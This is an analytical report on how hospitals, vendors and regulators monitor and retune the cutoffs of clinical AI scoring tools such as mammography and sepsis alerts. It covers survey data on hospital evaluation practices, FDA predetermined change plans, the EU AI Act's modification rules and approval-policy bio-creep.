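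An AI system can give lower scores to mammograms from other machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers found the best single cutoff for all the machines, then the best cutoff for each one.

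| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the shared cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Machine's own cutoff | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own cutoff | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

Separate cutoffs reduced the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the system found two more of the screen-detected cancers. The fall in flags is solid evidence of a benefit, but a gain of two cancers could easily be due to chance. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to divide the data, so they chose and tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms. The results therefore probably overstate the benefit of separate cutoffs, especially for the GE machine, whose data included only 20 screen-detected cancers.

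The researchers chose the cutoffs by maximizing the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In a population where about 0.6% of women have cancer, this implies that one missed cancer is as bad as roughly 170 false flags. A programme that weighed these errors differently would need different cutoffs for all three machines.

Even with a new cutoff, the system still missed about a quarter of the screen-detected cancers on images from Philips machines. The researchers suggest a programme may have to stop using the system on such machines. They suspect the vendor had trained it on too few Philips images, but can't rule out differences in image processing or positioning.

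Separate cutoffs can also mislead radiologists who see the scores. A score of 20 is above the cutoff for the Philips machine but well below the one for the Siemens machine, so a radiologist who reads images from both might dismiss a suspicious Philips image because its score looks low.

### Recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy

Recall rates are available within days and can be compared with human readers' rates for the same women, so they give good warning of a problem, as in Aberdeen. The London team also used recall rates to choose the new cutoff, which requires stronger assumptions.

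Because cancer is so rare in screening, the recall rate almost entirely reflects false positives. At a base rate of 0.8%, a reset that lowered sensitivity from 95% to 75% would make the system flag about nine fewer women with cancer among the 5,588 whom the London services screened afterwards. The recall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

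The Swiss data show how misleading flag rates alone can be. At the shared cutoff, the system flagged 5.0% of women screened on the Philips machine, while at least one of the two human readers had seen something abnormal in 8.2%. On the Siemens and GE machines, it flagged about four times as many women as the human readers did. A manager who knew only these rates would have raised the cutoff for Siemens and GE and left the Philips cutoff unchanged, although the system was missing more than a third of the cancers in women screened on the Philips machine.

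Some evidence from human readers supports recall targets. According to *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*, modelling for the English programme suggests that readers can find 99% of the cancers detectable by screening with a recall rate of 7% at a woman's first screen and 4% at later ones. Above those rates they find very few extra cancers, mostly early ones of low or intermediate grade. If software ranked women in a similar way, lowering its recall rate from 12% to 7% would miss few extra cancers. Kelly and colleagues found some support for this in their older data, where matching the system's specificity to that of human readers could reduce false positives and keep detection competitive.

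But software and people don't flag the same women. In the older data, which included three years of follow-up, the Google system flagged 54% of all cancers and the first reader 44%. The system's advantage came partly from interval cancers and cancers that readers found only at the next screen. A rule that keeps the system's recall rate close to the first reader's could remove some of these extra detections, and the loss wouldn't show up in the recall rate.

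An extra flag also helps only if somebody acts on it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study to the London work, tested this with 22 readers who arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the system's false recalls, but Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, write that the panels also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, mostly interval or next-round cancers that were hard to see. A stricter cutoff might therefore miss fewer additional cancers than the system's own sensitivity suggests, because arbitrators would have dismissed some of the flags it removed anyway.

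Missed cancers take years to appear. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reports rates of 0.55, 1.13 and 1.22 per 1,000 women in the first, second and third years after a clear screen. At those rates, the women screened in London after the reset would have about 16 interval cancers in three years, only three of them in the first year. A team that checked its new cutoff after twelve months would have very few cases to judge it by.

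### Choosing cutoffs by a procedure fixed in advance

A programme that already has outcome data can set cutoffs to match accuracy directly. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* did this with 257,671 Danish mammograms and two years of follow-up, using one cutoff to match the first reader's sensitivity and another to match the first reader's specificity. This avoids the weakness of a recall target, but the machines may be running different software by the time two years of outcomes are available.

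Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, set the cutoffs using a procedure written before the analysis. Their study, ARIES, covered 306,839 screens from three UK centres and tested the same system as in Aberdeen. The team randomly set aside some women from each centre, used their screens to confirm or adjust the cutoffs, and fixed the cutoffs before running the system on everyone else. All of a woman's screens went into the same group, and the model stayed the same.

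This prevents researchers from adjusting a cutoff until the final results look good. In simulations where the system replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, the recall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and detection barely changed, from 8.1 to 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Some of the researchers worked for the vendor, and follow-up for interval cancers was incomplete in the later years.

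The team disclosed that, for one of the two simulated workflows, it later switched to a stricter cutoff than planned because the product's intended use had changed. The women set aside were randomly selected from the same years as the women in the test, so their images would have included much the same mixture of machines and software. Good results under those conditions don't show that the cutoffs would still work after the next update.

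A service may also choose a preset cutoff for reasons other than accuracy, such as workload. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes how a Hungarian service moved the same vendor's system to a stricter cutoff before routine use because staff could not review so many flags. The new cutoff was one the vendor had defined in advance. The flag rate fell from 11.2% in the extended pilot to 7.4%.

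## Who monitors: vendors and the institutions that use their models

In Aberdeen, neither the vendor nor the university could have reset the cutoff alone, because the vendor controlled the model and the university held most of the outcome data. Many vendors and buyers of scoring systems are in a similar position.

A vendor knows how its model works and what data it was trained on. If the software sends scores back, the vendor can also compare sites. If the flag rate jumped at four hospitals in the same week, just after all four installed the same update, the vendor might guess the cause within a day, while each hospital would see only an unexplained increase. But the vendor often doesn't know which flagged patients turned out to be ill, how busy the nurses were, or whether a hospital had opened a new ward.

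The deploying institution knows these things or can find them out, and it hears complaints first. But it may not have the model's weights, the scores of unflagged cases, or a way to change the cutoff. Without those scores, it can't calculate a population stability index or review the cases just below the cutoff.

The Veterans Health Administration has both kinds of information for its own risk score, so Kolla and colleagues could recalculate old scores and compare them with outcomes. A hospital that buys its model usually can't do that alone.

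### What hospitals report about their own checks

The best figures on practice come from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the federal health IT office, analyses two rounds of the survey. In the 2024 round, 2,253 hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital.

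About 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their electronic health records. Of these, 80% used models from the company that supplied their record system, 52% used models from another company, and 50% had built their own. The next table shows how many of the hospitals with models had checked them.

| Type of check, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
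| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Subtracting the other responses leaves only about 3% of hospitals that said they had monitored none of their models. Nearly one in five didn't know, even though each hospital was supposed to give the questionnaire to the person who knew most about its health IT.

The wording also lets hospitals count models that received little testing. Hospitals reported what share of their models had been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A single test before launch would count as an evaluation for accuracy, and so might a test at another hospital in the same system. The third item combined evaluation with monitoring, so a single review one month after launch counts the same as a weekly control chart.

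The questionnaire gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. A hospital could measure both every year and still miss the fall in PPV that a lower base rate causes.

Paige Nong and colleagues published a separate analysis of the 2023 round in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota, the analysis used answers from 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which had predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive notes that these evaluations used the health system's own data.

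For the same year, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 63% had evaluated all or most. Nong and colleagues' 61% is close to the 63%, so they probably counted only hospitals that had checked most of their models. A writer could therefore use the same answers to claim that four fifths of hospitals test their models or that two fifths don't.

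In 2024, 38% of independent hospitals with models had evaluated or monitored all or most of them after launch, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems. The gap between the two groups in evaluating accuracy grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. 47% of critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds, had monitored all or most of their models.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues also found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins. Hospitals that built their own models also tested more, according to MedTech Dive. Building a model requires the same data and staff as testing one, so this doesn't show that buying a model makes a hospital careless.

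These percentages probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models well. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that replied and those that didn't, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had no good monitoring to report. Large chains may also have given the same answers for all their hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias in each year (85%, then 83%), which would be unlikely if each hospital had answered independently.

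About 74% of hospitals with models named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating them, and 38% named at least four of the five listed in the questionnaire. The most common was a committee for predictive models (66%), followed by heads of departments (60%). The questionnaire had no item on who may pause a model or change its cutoff, so these surveys can't show how often hospitals have that power.

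### What guidance and disclosure rules ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as non-binding.

Most of the advice in the Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is for hospitals. Before buying a tool, a hospital should find out how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that represents local conditions. The hospital and vendor should discuss monitoring when they negotiate the contract. After launch, the hospital should name the people responsible for monitoring, test the tool regularly, assess relevant outcomes and report persistent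 errors to the vendor. It should check a tool more often if clinical decisions depend on it.

Vendors have a smaller role. The guidance calls for feedback channels so that vendors can warn hospitals about model updates, which may require an unplanned check, and hospitals can report local problems to vendors. It also allows vendors to provide monitoring, for example through a dashboard in the record system.

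The guidance is less useful to a hospital whose cutoff fits badly. The Joint Commission and CHAI list three reasons why performance can change: models that keep learning, inputs that drift, and software updates. They don't mention a change in how common the outcome is. They also don't say how often to check a tool, which measure to use, or who may pause the tool or change its cutoff.

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals export only the minimum data necessary and prohibit any use that the contract doesn't name, which could make shared monitoring harder. These limits are sensible protection for patients, but a vendor can't compare sensitivity across sites without outcome data. Hospitals that want this comparison have to list monitoring as a permitted use and define which outcomes they will send.

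Federal rules briefly went further. Hospitals need certified record systems for some Medicare programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria. ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed in late 2023, added what *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in these systems.

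From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified product. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered, including the intended patients, the training data, the tool's performance, and how it would be maintained and monitored. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains, publish information about how they did so. They had to let selected users add to or revise the source attributes, so a hospital could have recorded its own results next to the vendor's.

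ONC has withdrawn these requirements. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and that it takes effect on December 28. The rule removes developers' duties to supply source attributes, to let users change them and to manage the risks of predictive tools, though developers may continue to do all of this voluntarily.

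ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Those reports are weak evidence about its value for monitoring. A nurse answering an alert has no time to read about training data, but a committee choosing a cutoff has good reason to. For example, the committee needs the base rate at which the vendor calibrated the scores to apply the odds correction. The reports also came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosures.

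The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) also opposed removing them and compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports commenters' broader worry that the new rule would move work from developers to hospitals, which would have to verify products themselves and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee. ONC replied that customers probably already paid for those features and might now see what each one cost. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings instead of lowering prices. A large hospital system may be able to negotiate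 for what it needs, but an independent 20-bed hospital has little bargaining power.

Even the old rule would not have settled who should act, because it required a vendor to describe how a tool would be monitored but did not assign anyone to monitor it at each hospital.

### Three ways to divide the work

A vendor can run everything, an institution can run everything, or they can share the work. The table compares the likely division of tasks.

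| Task | Vendor-run | Institution-run | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Vendor charts scores and flags at all sites | Institution charts flags, workload and outcomes | Vendor charts scores, institution charts the rest |
| Diagnose | Vendor compares sites, but may lack outcomes | Institution checks its own records, but can't compare sites | Vendor checks the software, institution checks patients and equipment |
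| Pause | Vendor can stop the scores, institution can ignore them | Institution | Institution, which then tells the vendor |
| Retune | Vendor | Institution, if the software allows it | Vendor calculates options, institution chooses |
| Retrain | Vendor | Institution, if it built the model | Vendor, using outcomes from institutions |
| Notify other sites | Vendor | Often nobody | Vendor, after a report from any site |

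Monitoring by the vendor requires the least from a hospital, but it can fail unnoticed. A vendor without outcome data can see that the number of flags has risen but not whether the additional flags are correct, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a favourable explanation.

The institution-run arrangement suits the Veterans Health Administration, which controls both the model and the records. For a hospital that bought its model, the most serious gap is in the last row. If the hospital discovers a fault, fifty others may have the same one, but it has no list of the vendor's other customers. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest sending reports without the hospital's name to an independent body, which could find patterns and alert others. They would treat a major loss of performance after an update as a safety event. But reporting is voluntary and depends on the hospital noticing the problem.

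Sharing the work can avoid both problems, but it creates new ways to miss a task. A hospital may assume the vendor's dashboard will raise an alarm, while the vendor assumes the hospital is checking outcomes. This worked well in Aberdeen, but that was a research project with its own data scientists and secure storage for the records. A hospital that buys a sepsis score as one feature of its record system may have neither.

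### Why the power to pause is usually local

A hospital can stop using a model without understanding how it works. It can hide the alert or tell nurses not to respond, then restore the alert the next day. The first signs of trouble, such as complaints and long queues, also appear at the hospital. Calling the vendor would only add delay, and the vendor doesn't know whether staff can manage without the tool. Wong and colleagues therefore treat the ability to assess and disable alerts quickly as a responsibility of the health system. The University of Michigan disabled alerts in 2020.

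Retuning requires much more, because someone has to know the scores above and below the cutoff, estimate how errors would change if it moved, and have access to the setting. The vendor may have fixed the cutoff in the software, or the contract may allow only the vendor to change it. In some cases the law also limits who may change it.

A pause has the same effect as raising the cutoff above every possible score. An institution that can pause but not retune therefore has only two cutoffs, the vendor's and one that flags nobody. During the imaginary service's outbreak, an institution with staff for 650 reviews a week would have to choose between 950 flags and none, although a cutoff of 1.97 would have matched its staffing and still caught 419 true cases.

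A local pause also helps only when there are too many flags. When a new machine lowers everybody's score, as in the earlier example, nobody complains. Even if somebody noticed, a pause would raise missed cases from 73 to 200 a week.

Pausing the software gets harder once an institution has reorganized its work around it. A breast-screening programme that has replaced one of the two human readers of each image with software can't switch it off immediately unless enough readers are available to take over. The right to pause is then of little use unless the institution has planned how to do the work without the software.

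Vendors sometimes need to pause a model too. If an update has corrupted the scores everywhere, waiting for each hospital to discover the problem would waste days. But if the vendor stops the scores without warning, ward staff may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patients need urgent attention. Pausing the model is much safer if staff can see on their screens that the system is off.

### The case for central retuning

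A vendor or national body that collects outcomes from many sites can detect a fault they share much faster than any site could alone. In the earlier example, a clinic with 500 cases a week needed 22 weeks to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Fifty such clinics pooling their outcomes would need about three days, plus the usual delay before outcomes arrive.

Central retuning also keeps the cutoff the same at every clinic. A patient who moves between two clinics would get the same response to the same score, and analysts could compare the clinics' results without correcting for different cutoffs. A single cutoff is also easier to maintain, because a vendor that retrains its model has to replace one cutoff instead of fifty.

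But pooling can hide a fault at a single site. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at only one of the fifty clinics, the pooled figure falls to 79.8%. By the same formula, detecting that change would take about 25 million cases, or 19 years of data from all fifty clinics. The affected clinic could have found the fault in 22 weeks. A central monitor has to check each site as well as the total, and these extra checks produce many more false alarms unless it sets a stricter limit for each site.

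A cutoff change that a vendor applies to all its customers can also be wrong for most of them. Suppose several hospitals use the imaginary service, and the vendor responds to an outbreak at one of them by lowering everyone's cutoff from 1.64 to 1.19. This is right for the hospital with the outbreak if error costs haven't changed. At a hospital where the base rate is still 2%, weekly flags would double from 650 to about 1,330. Staff would review about 660 more false flags to find 21 more true cases. That is roughly 32 false flags for each additional true case, while the original cutoff implied that they were willing to accept about 18.

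The vendor could avoid this by calculating a separate cutoff for each hospital, but it would still need each hospital's outcomes, or at least a reliable estimate of its base rate, and it would give up most of the consistency.

### The case for local retuning

Local staff know when the base rate has changed for an ordinary reason, such as a new clinic that refers sicker patients. They also know how many flags they can review. The choice of a cutoff depends on staffing and on how bad each kind of error is, so there is a good argument that the people who answer for those errors should make it. If a patient dies after the system failed to flag her, her family will ask the hospital to explain, and it would be a poor explanation to say that the vendor chose the cutoff.

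An accountable institution can still choose badly. U.S. Bank controlled its own alert limits and kept them low to save on staff. A hospital with too few nurses has a similar incentive to raise its cutoff, and the harm falls on the patients it doesn't flag. An outside body that compared cutoffs across hospitals would be more likely to notice this.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely, and better management can't solve that. Suppose a hospital has 25 confirmed sepsis cases in a year and its model caught 20. The model's measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. If the hospital retuned the threshold whenever the yearly figure moved by ten points, it would mostly be responding to chance. Waiting for more cases doesn't help much, because four years of records may cover several versions of the model.

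As a compromise, a hospital can combine its own results with those of similar hospitals, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose sensitivity averages 80% across a network, and true sensitivity varies between its hospitals with a standard deviation of five points. A small hospital catches only 15 of its 25 cases, or 60%. With so few cases, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about eight points, so the local result gets a weight of 28% and the combined estimate is about 74%. If a larger hospital caught 150 of 250, also 60%, its own result would get a weight of 80% and the combined estimate would be about 64%. The small hospital should therefore be slower to conclude that its cutoff is wrong.

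Someone outside the small hospital would have to do these calculations, but its staff would still have to confirm outcomes and send them in. That may be a heavy burden where one person looks after all the computers. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend using existing quality and safety teams where possible and matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. A network could use the outcomes to produce a short list of cutoffs, with the expected number of flags and missed cases at each, and let the hospital choose. If the vendor ran the network, it would be assessing its own product, so hospitals would have good reason to want an outside check of the figures.

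## Who may authorize a change: medical-device law and the EU AI Act

Even if a hospital and its vendor agree on a better cutoff, they may not be legally free to use it. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is often legally a medical device, and a vendor may need approval before selling it. Moving the cutoff changes the software's sensitivity and specificity, so a regulator that judged the device partly on those numbers has reason to care about the change.

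If a hospital or vendor moves the cutoff because the base rate has changed, whose permission they need depends mostly on which of them moves it and whether the vendor planned for the adjustment.

### When a new cutoff needs FDA review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices. Under federal law, some programs that support a clinician's decisions are not medical devices if they meet several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The vendor of such a program can change its cutoff without asking the FDA.

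Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The vendor then needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For the riskiest devices, which go through a stricter process called premarket approval, the test covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly. In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA listed software changes that may require a new submission, including those that significantly affect a device's clinical functionality or performance specifications.

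A large enough change to the cutoff seems to fit that description. Raising the imaginary service's cutoff from 1.64 to 1.97 lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and a vendor would struggle to argue that this drop is insignificant. A much smaller change might not need review, though the vendor would still have to document it. Neither test depends on why the vendor changed the cutoff or how long the change will last.

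A vendor can avoid the problem by designing the cutoff as a user setting. Innolitics reproduces an FDA clearance for Avenda Health's prostate cancer planning software, which gives each point in the prostate a probability of cancer and draws the tumour's boundary using a threshold the user selects. A doctor who picks a different threshold is still using the device as FDA authorized it. But that doctor is looking at one patient's scan and can see what the new threshold leaves out. A hospital that raises a sepsis cutoff changes it for every inpatient, and staff don't see which patients the software no longer flags.

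### Predetermined change plans

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed FDA to authorize a device and future changes to it at the same time. The vendor submits a predetermined change control plan, and if FDA authorizes the plan, the vendor can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance for devices that use AI, reissued in August 2025. Plans are optional, as officials stressed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

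A plan has three parts. For the imaginary service, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The vendor may set the cutoff anywhere from 1.19 to 1.81 at a hospital whose base rate has changed, at most once a month.
- **Modification protocol.** The vendor estimates the new base rate from recent confirmed outcomes, tests the proposed cutoff on separate cases, and rejects it if sensitivity is below 75%. It then tells the hospital's staff about the change.
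- **Impact assessment.** The vendor sets out how many more cases the service would miss at the highest cutoff, how many more false flags it would raise at the lowest, and how it would limit both risks.

In the outbreak, this plan would let the vendor raise the cutoff to 1.81 and reduce weekly flags from 950 to about 780. A hospital with staff for only 650 reviews would want a cutoff of 1.97, which is outside the plan.

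FDA wants plans to specify whether a change will apply to every customer or only to some, and what local conditions would justify a local change. A vendor therefore has to choose between central and local retuning when it writes the plan. The vendor should also state how often it expects to make changes and whether software will make them automatically. FDA suggests limiting how far automatic changes can go.

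The guidance lists three types of change that may suit a plan: better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of input such as a different model of scanner, and use in a specific group of patients. Moving a cutoff for a new base rate isn't on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and such a change is specific and easy to test. It is harder to meet the requirement that a change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. A higher cutoff misses more cases, so the vendor would have to show that the reduction in false positives justifies those misses at the new base rate.

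The webinar's worked example is an imaging system whose vendor may make it detect lesions faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above preset levels. A plan for changing cutoffs could set similar minimums. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, but vendors can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether any authorized plan already sets such minimums.

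A vendor also can't write a plan after an outbreak begins and use it immediately, because adding a plan to a device already on the market generally requires a new submission. Changing an authorized plan generally requires one too. If a vendor departs from its plan, FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, and can ask a court to order its seizure or stop its sale. The vendor in the example would take a serious legal risk if it moved the cutoff to 1.97 to help an overworked hospital.

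### Monitoring after authorization

A change plan should include monitoring in real use where applicable, and section 515C lets FDA require vendors to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. For other devices, FDA relies heavily on reports of adverse events such as injuries and malfunctions, which are a poor way to detect drift. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Babic and colleagues found that drift can't be reported because it "does not constitute an adverse event" in itself.

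A hospital can report that a patient died after the software failed to flag her. But if sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, there may be no single event to report, because each missed case looks like one of the expected misses. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests it had not yet settled on a method.

### The EU AI Act

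In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation governs clinical software. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, so vendors of high-risk medical AI must comply with both laws. The Act calls the vendor a provider and the hospital a deployer.

The EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including most medical devices that need outside certification.

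Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

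Raising a sepsis cutoff doesn't change the software's purpose, since it still looks for sepsis. But it could affect compliance, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and providers must declare that level in their instructions. A system sold as having 80% sensitivity might no longer comply if the new cutoff lowered its sensitivity to 70%. The Act doesn't specify how large a drop would matter.

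The provider can avoid this uncertainty by having the original assessment cover a range of cutoffs. If it covered every cutoff from 1.19 to 1.97, a move within that range wouldn't be a substantial modification under Article 3(23), however much it changed sensitivity. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. A fixed model with an adjustable cutoff doesn't learn, so its provider would have to rely on the general definition in Article 3(23).

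Afdideh and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still ambiguous and that EU law has no equivalent of FDA's change plans. I think the definition leaves room for a planned range of cutoffs, but a provider can't get the assurance that an authorized FDA plan gives. A change approved under the AI Act could still need review under the Medical Devices Regulation.

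Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes it risky for a hospital to change a threshold on its own, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The hospital would then take on all of a provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment, technical documentation and a quality management system, which few hospitals would accept just to use a different cutoff. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would still have to cooperate and supply the necessary information.

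Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health or safety at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The Act does not give hospitals a general right to adjust the system.

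Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which may come from deployers or other sources. Confirmed outcomes from hospitals would help with retuning, but the article doesn't specify which outcomes a hospital must supply or how quickly.

The Act may also discourage cautious vendors from updating old cutoffs, even bad ones. High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If a new cutoff counted as such a change, the system would lose its exemption.

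In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern clinical software, and the AI Act does not apply. A significant change to a certified device may need a new review. In 2023 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for change plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles describe what a good plan contains but don't authorize any change.

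### A sepsis cutoff raised for six weeks

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alert with the same numbers as the imaginary service and faces the same outbreak. The hospital can't hire more nurses, so it wants to raise the cutoff from 1.64 to 1.97 for six weeks. Over that period, the higher cutoff would prevent about 1,430 false alerts but leave about 370 more patients with sepsis unflagged.

The next table shows who would have to agree to a change, assuming the software is a medical device and the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

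| Who makes the change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, using a setting the vendor provides | Hospital alone | Hospital alone, within the instructions |
| Vendor, within a range it planned | Vendor, under an authorized change plan | Vendor, if the original assessment covered the range |
| Vendor, outside any planned range | FDA, if the change is significant | New assessment, if the modification is substantial |
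| Hospital, by altering locked software | Uncertain | Hospital may become the provider |
| Hospital, by switching off the alerts | Hospital alone | Hospital alone |

The fourth row is uncertain in the United States because FDA's rules on changes apply mainly to manufacturers. But under those rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications can count as a remanufacturer. A hospital that edited the vendor's software to raise the cutoff might fit that definition.

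The hospital could get nearly the same result without changing the software. If nurses can see the scores, managers could tell them to respond only to alerts with scores of at least 1.97. American law would probably treat this as a decision about patient care. The EU AI Act lets the people overseeing a system disregard its output in a particular situation, but a standing order to ignore a third of all alerts might conflict with the vendor's instructions. Patients who score between 1.64 and 1.97 would be no better off than if the vendor had raised the cutoff.

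In both places, switching off the alerts needs nobody's approval, but it would leave about 2,880 more patients with sepsis unflagged over the six weeks. Raising the cutoff might require a regulator's consent, even though it would leave only about 370 more unflagged.

### How acceptable changes can add up to a bad one

Regulators have a good reason to review even small changes carefully. In drug testing, a new drug often passes if it is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, effectiveness can decline step by step, which researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

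A new version counted as acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points below the old version's and at least one of them was higher. In one test, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each version passes, but both measures fall by 1.25 points every two versions.

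Feng and colleagues compared several approval rules. The table shows the average final sensitivity over 50 runs, for this test and for another in which the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
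| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version failed in the first test. After about nine changes, sensitivity had fallen by seven points and specificity by about as much. In 10,000 cases at a base rate of 2%, that means about 15 more missed cases and 670 more false flags. Comparing only with the original worked in the first test but did worse in the second, because a version could lose most of the earlier improvements and still look acceptable next to the original.

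The last rule is one of two safeguards that Feng and colleagues proposed. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. It also has an error budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals within a fixed period. Each round of testing uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the round is far enough in the past. The second safeguard works similarly but increases the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous best. The two safeguards performed almost identically in both tests.

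Moving a cutoff back and forth can't cause the decline in the first test, because a cutoff trades sensitivity for specificity along a fixed curve. But repeated moves in one direction can each pass that test. Suppose the imaginary service raises its cutoff five times, and each move lowers sensitivity by four points and raises specificity. Each move is acceptable compared with the version just before it. After the fifth, sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 60%, and the service misses 80 people a week instead of 40. A rule that compared each version with all the earlier ones would have stopped the second move, which takes sensitivity eight points below the original.

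FDA's approach to change plans includes some protection of this kind. According to the webinar, the impact assessment should compare each changed version with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the changes. If another vendor seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan. Once a later submission has cleared the changed version, other vendors can use that version for comparison.

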